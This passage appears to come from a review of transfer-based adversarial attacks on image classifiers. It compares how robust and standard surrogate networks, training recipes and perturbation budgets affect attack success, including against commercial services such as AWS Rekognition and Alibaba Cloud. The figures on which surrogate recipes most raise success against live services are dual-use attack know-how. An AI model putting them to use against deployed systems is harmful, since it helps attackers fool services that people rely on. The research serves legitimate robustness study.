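| Robust | Standard | 73.4 | 34.8 | 29.8 |
| Standard | Robust | 51.9 | 30.0 | 15.7 |
| Robust | Robust | 86.8 | 36.4 | 29.5 |

Both studies found that a robust surrogate works better against a robust target. In *Defense That Attacks*, the advantage was 35 points and held across architectures. It was smaller in Fenaux and colleagues' study, where most attacks on defended targets still failed. On CIFAR-10, their best attack raised the error rate of defended targets by 17.2 points, from 12.3% on unaltered images. The best attack from an undefended surrogate raised it by 4.6 points. Dividing 17.2 by 4.6, Fenaux and colleagues say that evaluations using only undefended surrogates can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

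The studies' results conflict for standard targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust surrogates beat standard ones by 6 points, while in Fenaux and colleagues' results they lost by 23 points on ImageNet and 56 on CIFAR-10. The most likely reason is the difference in perturbation budget. RobustBench tests its ImageNet defenses at 4/255, and an attacker can find few effective perturbations of that size on a network that withstands them. At 16/255, the perturbations are much larger than those such networks usually train against, and the smoothness of a robust surrogate, which should matter more over a longer attack path, can then help.

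A robust surrogate could also win partly because the standard surrogate it was compared with was weak. EfficientNet's original recipe includes AutoAugment, so the standard EfficientNet-B0 surrogate in *Defense That Attacks* may have been trained with strong augmentation. Fenaux and colleagues used the models named in each attack's original paper where they could, so the undefended surrogates in their study also had no common recipe.

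### How far a large budget inflates the rates

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns about untargeted tests at 16/255, and its warning applies to these results. A change that large can damage the image's content enough that many models fail on it, even if they share no weakness of the kind that matters for transfer.

*Defense That Attacks* counts every misclassified image as a success, including images that the target would have got wrong without any attack. These ordinary errors can't explain its main result, because they were the same for standard and robust surrogates. At the same budget, adversarially trained targets correctly classified 48.1% of the images crafted on standard surrogates and only 13.2% of those crafted on robust ones. The kind of damage could still differ. Images crafted on robust networks often contain visible features of other classes, as Ross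 and Doshi-Velez saw with digits, so a 16/255 perturbation may damage the picture more when it is crafted on a robust surrogate.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* uses several controls to reduce this problem. Its main test is untargeted at 4/255, and it adds targeted attacks at 16/255, where damage to the image alone is unlikely to produce the chosen class. It counts only images that every system in a comparison classifies correctly before the attack. It also divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target, to distinguish a poor surrogate from a target that is hard to fool with any attack. For example, if a transfer attack fools a robust classifier 20% of the time and a white-box attack fools it 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.5.

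Under these controls, plain PGD still transferred between robust classifiers of different architectures. Transfer between a robust and a non-robust model could be poor even when they shared an architecture. This agrees with Fenaux and colleagues about small budgets, and it suggests that similar training can matter more than similar architectures. The paper's most striking figure, an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255, is for purifiers, which clean an image before classification. The surrogate and target systems in those tests shared a classifier and differed only in the purifier, so the figure isn't comparable with transfer between separately trained networks.

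| | Fenaux and colleagues | *Defense That Attacks* | *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | Public RobustBench collection | Newly trained with one method | Published classifiers, purifiers and image encoders |
| Attack | Nine transfer attacks | Momentum with gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels | PGD |
| Untargeted budget | 4/255 or 8/255 | 16/255 | 4/255 |
| Errors on unaltered images | Listed separately | Counted as successes | Excluded |

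### Does more robustness make a better surrogate?

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate's degree of robustness affects transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and drew one model at random from each. They used these ten as surrogates to attack the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they concluded that robustness isn't a significant factor.

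That conclusion is too strong for ten surrogates. A correlation of 0.5 measured on ten points is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the test could easily miss a substantial relationship. A correlation coefficient also measures only linear trends. If transfer rose with robustness and then fell, as it does in the experiments on adversarial training, the coefficient could be close to zero.

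The result is compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that slightly robust surrogates transfer best to ordinary convolutional networks. Their best surrogate was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, which is 61 times as large. The RobustBench models are trained to resist perturbations on that larger scale, and Fenaux and colleagues measured the correlation only on defended targets. An attacker choosing among heavily defended public models can probably ignore their ranking, but the result is little help in choosing between a slightly robust model and a standard one.

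### Choosing without knowing the target

An attacker usually doesn't know whether the target has a defense. Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of surrogate as a game between attacker and defender, and their figures give a simple rule. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the probability that the target is undefended. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the expected success rates are

standard surrogate: 58.2·q + 30.0·(1 − q)

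robust surrogate: 34.8·q + 36.4·(1 − q)

The two are equal at q = 0.215, and the same calculation gives about 0.20 on CIFAR-10. At these budgets, a robust surrogate is the better choice only if the attacker is roughly 80% sure that the target has a defense. At 16/255, the robust surrogate does better on average in both cases in *Defense That Attacks*, so the choice doesn't depend on q.

If the defender reveals whether the model has a defense, the attacker's expected success rises surprisingly little, by at most 1.04 points for any of the nine attacks. This is partly because the game assumes that the defender already chooses well, and the best choice is nearly always to defend.

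### Retraining a download

The LGV attack first fine-tunes its surrogate at a high learning rate. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, LGV images from the median defended CIFAR-10 surrogate fooled undefended targets 91.9% of the time, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 30%. From an undefended surrogate, LGV reached 98.4%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training, which includes no adversarial examples, removes much of the surrogate's robustness. Against defended targets, LGV reached 18.7% from the same defended surrogate, compared with 29.5% for VNI-FGSM, as one would expect if the surrogate had lost what it shared with those targets.

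This fits the CIFAR-10 result in which the same kind of fine-tuning damaged surrogates trained with SAM. A short period of ordinary training at a high learning rate seems to erase much of the effect of a special training recipe, whether or not that effect helped the attacker. It might therefore also repair a downloaded model trained with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, if the attacker fine-tunes it on unmixed images with hard labels. Conversely, in the ImageNette experiments, 50 epochs of fine-tuning with mixup were enough to spoil a pretrained network as a surrogate. Fine-tuning torchvision's second ResNet50 weights without mixing or soft labels, and comparing the result with the first weights, would show how much of the lost transfer an attacker can recover without training from scratch.

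## Tests on commercial image-recognition services

The experiments described so far targeted networks that researchers could download or train themselves. Two studies tested whether the surrogate's training also matters against commercial services, and the later one claims to contradict the earlier one.

### What counts as fooling a service

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. These services return several labels per image, each with a confidence score, from vocabularies far larger than a surrogate's ten classes. For one photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would count this result as a mistake.

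To avoid this problem, Mao and colleagues sent unaltered pictures of each class to each service and selected by hand the returned labels that were acceptable for that class. They also ignored any label below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, because the last two give low scores to many of their labels. They then calculated two rates:

- The misclassification rate, for untargeted attacks, is the share of altered images for which no acceptable label for the original class remains above the threshold.
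- The matching rate, for targeted attacks, is the share for which an acceptable label for the surrogate's (wrong) prediction appears above the threshold.

An image can match the surrogate's label without counting as misclassified. If the surrogate mistakes the altered baseball for a balloon, and the service returns "Balloon" at 60% and "Sports" at 55%, the targeted attack has succeeded but the untargeted one has failed, because "Sports" is still a correct label.

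Both rates depend on the hand-made lists. If a list omits acceptable labels, the misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate too low. If it includes overly broad labels such as "Sports", the errors go the other way. The misclassification rate also includes images the service would have misclassified without any attack.

### The 2022 study

Mao and colleagues tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on 200 original pictures each, for a total of 36,000 altered images. They used nine attacks, which implies 20 surrogates. Eighteen were ResNets, covering three depths, with and without pretraining on ImageNet, and three versions of the training data: unmodified, augmented and adversarial. The team repeated the tests on a second task, classifying faces as male or female, but left out Google, which doesn't offer that function.

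They then fitted linear regressions to the ResNet results, with a term for each service, attack and training choice. The table gives the estimated change in the untargeted success rate, in percentage points, with standard errors.

| Change to the surrogate's training | Objects | Female faces | Male faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented data | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +0.8 ± 0.6 | +1.0 ± 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | +1.0 ± 0.5 | −2.1 ± 0.6 | −1.6 ± 0.5 |
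| Pretraining | −1.8 ± 0.4 | +1.9 ± 0.5 | +1.3 ± 0.4 |

Mao and colleagues concluded that neither adversarial training nor augmentation correlates strongly with transfer. They also found that training choices interact differently from task to task, so building a good surrogate takes trial and error. The choice of attack mattered much more. On the object task, the service alone explained 64.5% of the variance in success. Adding pretraining and the two data variants raised that to 65.6%, and adding the attack raised it to 89.9%.

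On faces, adversarial training lowered the average success rate by only a small number of percentage points, but the rate was only 6% to 7%, so this removed roughly a quarter to a third of the successes.

The services' average misclassification rates may also overstate how well the attacks transfer. Google's average was 23.2%, from which Mao and colleagues infer that even an inexperienced attacker can succeed more than 20% of the time. But the regression implies a rate of about 19% on Google for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes changes so small that they rarely transfer. Most of Google's 23.2% may therefore be ordinary errors or labels missing from the lists. The same calculation gives about 15% for Baidu and 2% to 3% for AWS and Alibaba. These figures are rough, because the regression assumes that each attack adds the same number of points on every service.

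### Mixup, smoothing and penalties against three services

Zhang and colleagues sent the adversarial images from their ImageNette surrogates to AWS, Baidu and Alibaba, using the code that Mao and colleagues released. The table gives untargeted success rates for PGD.

| Surrogate's training | AWS, 8/255 (%) | AWS, 16/255 (%) | Baidu, 16/255 (%) | Alibaba, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 13.4 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
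| Mixup | 8.6 | 10.8 | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| CutMix | 8.0 | 10.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Label smoothing | 9.6 | 12.0 | 43.0 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 10.4 | 23.6 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| SAM | 10.2 | 16.4 | 59.2 | 68.2 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 11.0 | 28.4 | 63.8 | 93.4 |

The ranking of training methods is much the same as in the laboratory. Across the three services and two budgets, mixup, CutMix and label smoothing did worse than standard training in 17 of 18 comparisons, while SAM, the input-gradient penalty and their combination did better in all 18. On Alibaba, changing only the surrogate's training recipe could raise the attack's success rate from 29.2% to 93.4%.

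The published table doesn't give the strength of mixup or CutMix. On Alibaba, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, successful attacks fell by 35% with mixup and 44% with CutMix, compared with the standard surrogate. Against the laboratory VGG16 at the same budget, they fell by 29% with the weakest mixup setting and 53% with the strongest, and by 42% and 69% with the corresponding CutMix settings. The cloud results therefore look more like those of the mild settings, although any errors on unaltered images would make the proportional loss look smaller than it is.

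On AWS at 8/255, chance could account for all of the differences between surrogates. The 13 surrogates had success rates between 7.8% and 11.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Every rate in the full table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that each one comes from 500 images. A rate near 10% would then have a standard error of 1.3 points. Many of the successes may also be images that AWS gets wrong anyway, but the table has no row for unaltered images to check this. At 16/255 the differences on AWS are clear, though even the best surrogate's examples failed more than 70% of the time.

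The targeted results on AWS suggest a problem with the label lists. With the standard surrogate at 8/255, the targeted success rate was 23.0%, more than twice the untargeted rate of 9.4%, although forcing a chosen label should be harder. The other surrogates had similar targeted rates, from 20.4% to 29.2%. The most likely explanation is that some of the lists contain labels so broad that many images match the target class without any attack. Alibaba's targeted rates look more believable. At 16/255 they were 6.4% for the standard surrogate, 2.8% for mixup and 18.0% for SAM with the input-gradient penalty.

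### Whether the studies conflict

Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict Mao and colleagues' finding on augmentation and adversarial training. The two studies' designs have little in common apart from the services they tested.

| | Mao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 18 ResNets per task in the regressions | ResNet50 with 13 training recipes |
| Augmentation | Flips, rotations, shifts, perspective and color changes | Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing |
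| Adversarial training | One version | Budgets of 1 and 5 |
| Attack | Nine, pooled in one regression | PGD |
| Perturbation budget | 0.1, or 25.5/255 | 8/255 and 16/255 |
| Original images | 200 per task | Probably 500 |

The studies' results on augmentation barely conflict, because they tested different techniques. Mao and colleagues used operations that change the pixels but not the label. The closest equivalent in the later study is Cutout, which changed untargeted success on AWS and Baidu by between −5.4 and +0.2 points. The large losses came from mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, which all change the labels.

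Pooling nine attacks can't explain why Mao and colleagues found no effect of augmentation. In the later study, mixup lowered untargeted success by 8.6 points, averaged over the three services and both budgets. Three of the nine pooled attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. If mixup had no effect on those three and the full effect on the other six, the regression would still show a loss of about 5.8 points, more than ten times the standard error. Mao and colleagues would probably have detected this harm if they had tested mixup.

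The disagreement about adversarial training is more genuine, but several differences between the studies could explain it, including the strength of the training. In Zhang and colleagues' results, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1 raised average untargeted success by 12.1 points over standard training, while a budget of 5 lowered it by 0.4 points. A study that tested only one strength could therefore find either a large gain or none.

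Pooling the nine attacks matters more here because slight adversarial training seems to help largely through smoothness, which benefits attacks that take many steps within a large perturbation budget. Only two of the nine attacks do this. If the gain were 12.1 points for those two and zero for the rest, the pooled estimate would be 2.7 points, compared with the 1.0 that Mao and colleagues found.

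On the object task, Mao and colleagues also trained only the last layer of their pretrained surrogates, so augmentation or adversarial training could change how the network combined its existing features but not the features themselves. The regression's interaction terms are consistent with this limit for augmentation, which raised untargeted success by 1.4 points for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch but did not raise it for a pretrained one. The limit doesn't explain the result for adversarial training, which had no clear effect on the ResNet-18 trained from scratch either (0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.6).

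The perturbation budget may be the most important difference. Mao and colleagues added random noise that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 0.1, redrawing it up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. Although this used no gradients, the misclassification rates were 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS, each higher than the rate their regression gives for any of the nine attacks on that service. Selection may explain part of the success, since pictures on which noise fools a surrogate are probably easy to misclassify. Still, if random noise does as well as a gradient attack, the quality of the surrogate's gradient can't matter much, and neither can the training that shaped it. With a budget of 16/255 on Alibaba, by contrast, the same attack gave very different results from different surrogates, so the direction of the perturbation clearly mattered.

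The regressions also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The object regression has 648 observations, but they come from only 18 networks, each used with nine attacks on four services. Results from the same network aren't independent, so the uncertainty about a training choice is larger than the standard errors imply. A follow-up with VGG surrogates of four depths has the same problem. VGG-16 did 7.8 points better than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. Mao and colleagues read this as evidence for an ideal depth, but one lucky training run could produce the same result. In the laboratory, surrogates trained with the same input-gradient penalty but different random seeds differed by tens of points. Some of the apparently chaotic interactions between training choices may also be due to variation between training runs.

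The same caution applies to the later study, whose cloud results have no error bars. Its rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a single surrogate per recipe. The input-gradient penalty's lead over the Jacobian penalty on Alibaba (86.0% against 79.6%) could therefore be due to chance. The gap between either penalty and mixup is far too large to be explained by chance.

### What a test on a live service can show

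Zhang and colleagues' laboratory targets had the same training data as the surrogates, whereas the companies presumably trained their services on different and much larger collections. The ranking of surrogates largely held on the services too, which makes it less likely that the ranking depends on shared training data.

Tests on commercial services can't show why one surrogate does better than another, because nobody outside the company can measure how similar the surrogate's gradients are to those of the company's model. If Baidu had trained its classifier with mixup, for example, outsiders couldn't tell from the results.

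Success rates from different dates aren't comparable, because a company can replace its model at any time without telling anyone. Mao and colleagues note that Amazon says Rekognition continues to learn from new data. Their average misclassification rate on AWS was 7.1%, and Zhang and colleagues' standard surrogate reached 9.4% at 8/255, but the difference could come from the model, the pictures, the label lists or the attack. Comparing surrogates within one study is safer if the service didn't change during the test. Sending the unaltered pictures at the start and end would check this and also measure the service's ordinary errors.

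The February 2026 benchmark and Fenaux and colleagues' study are newer, but both attacked downloaded networks, so neither shows how current services respond to different surrogates. Repeating the 2023 test with the released surrogates would take little work. Testing 500 images from each of 13 training recipes at one perturbation budget would require 6,500 submissions per service.
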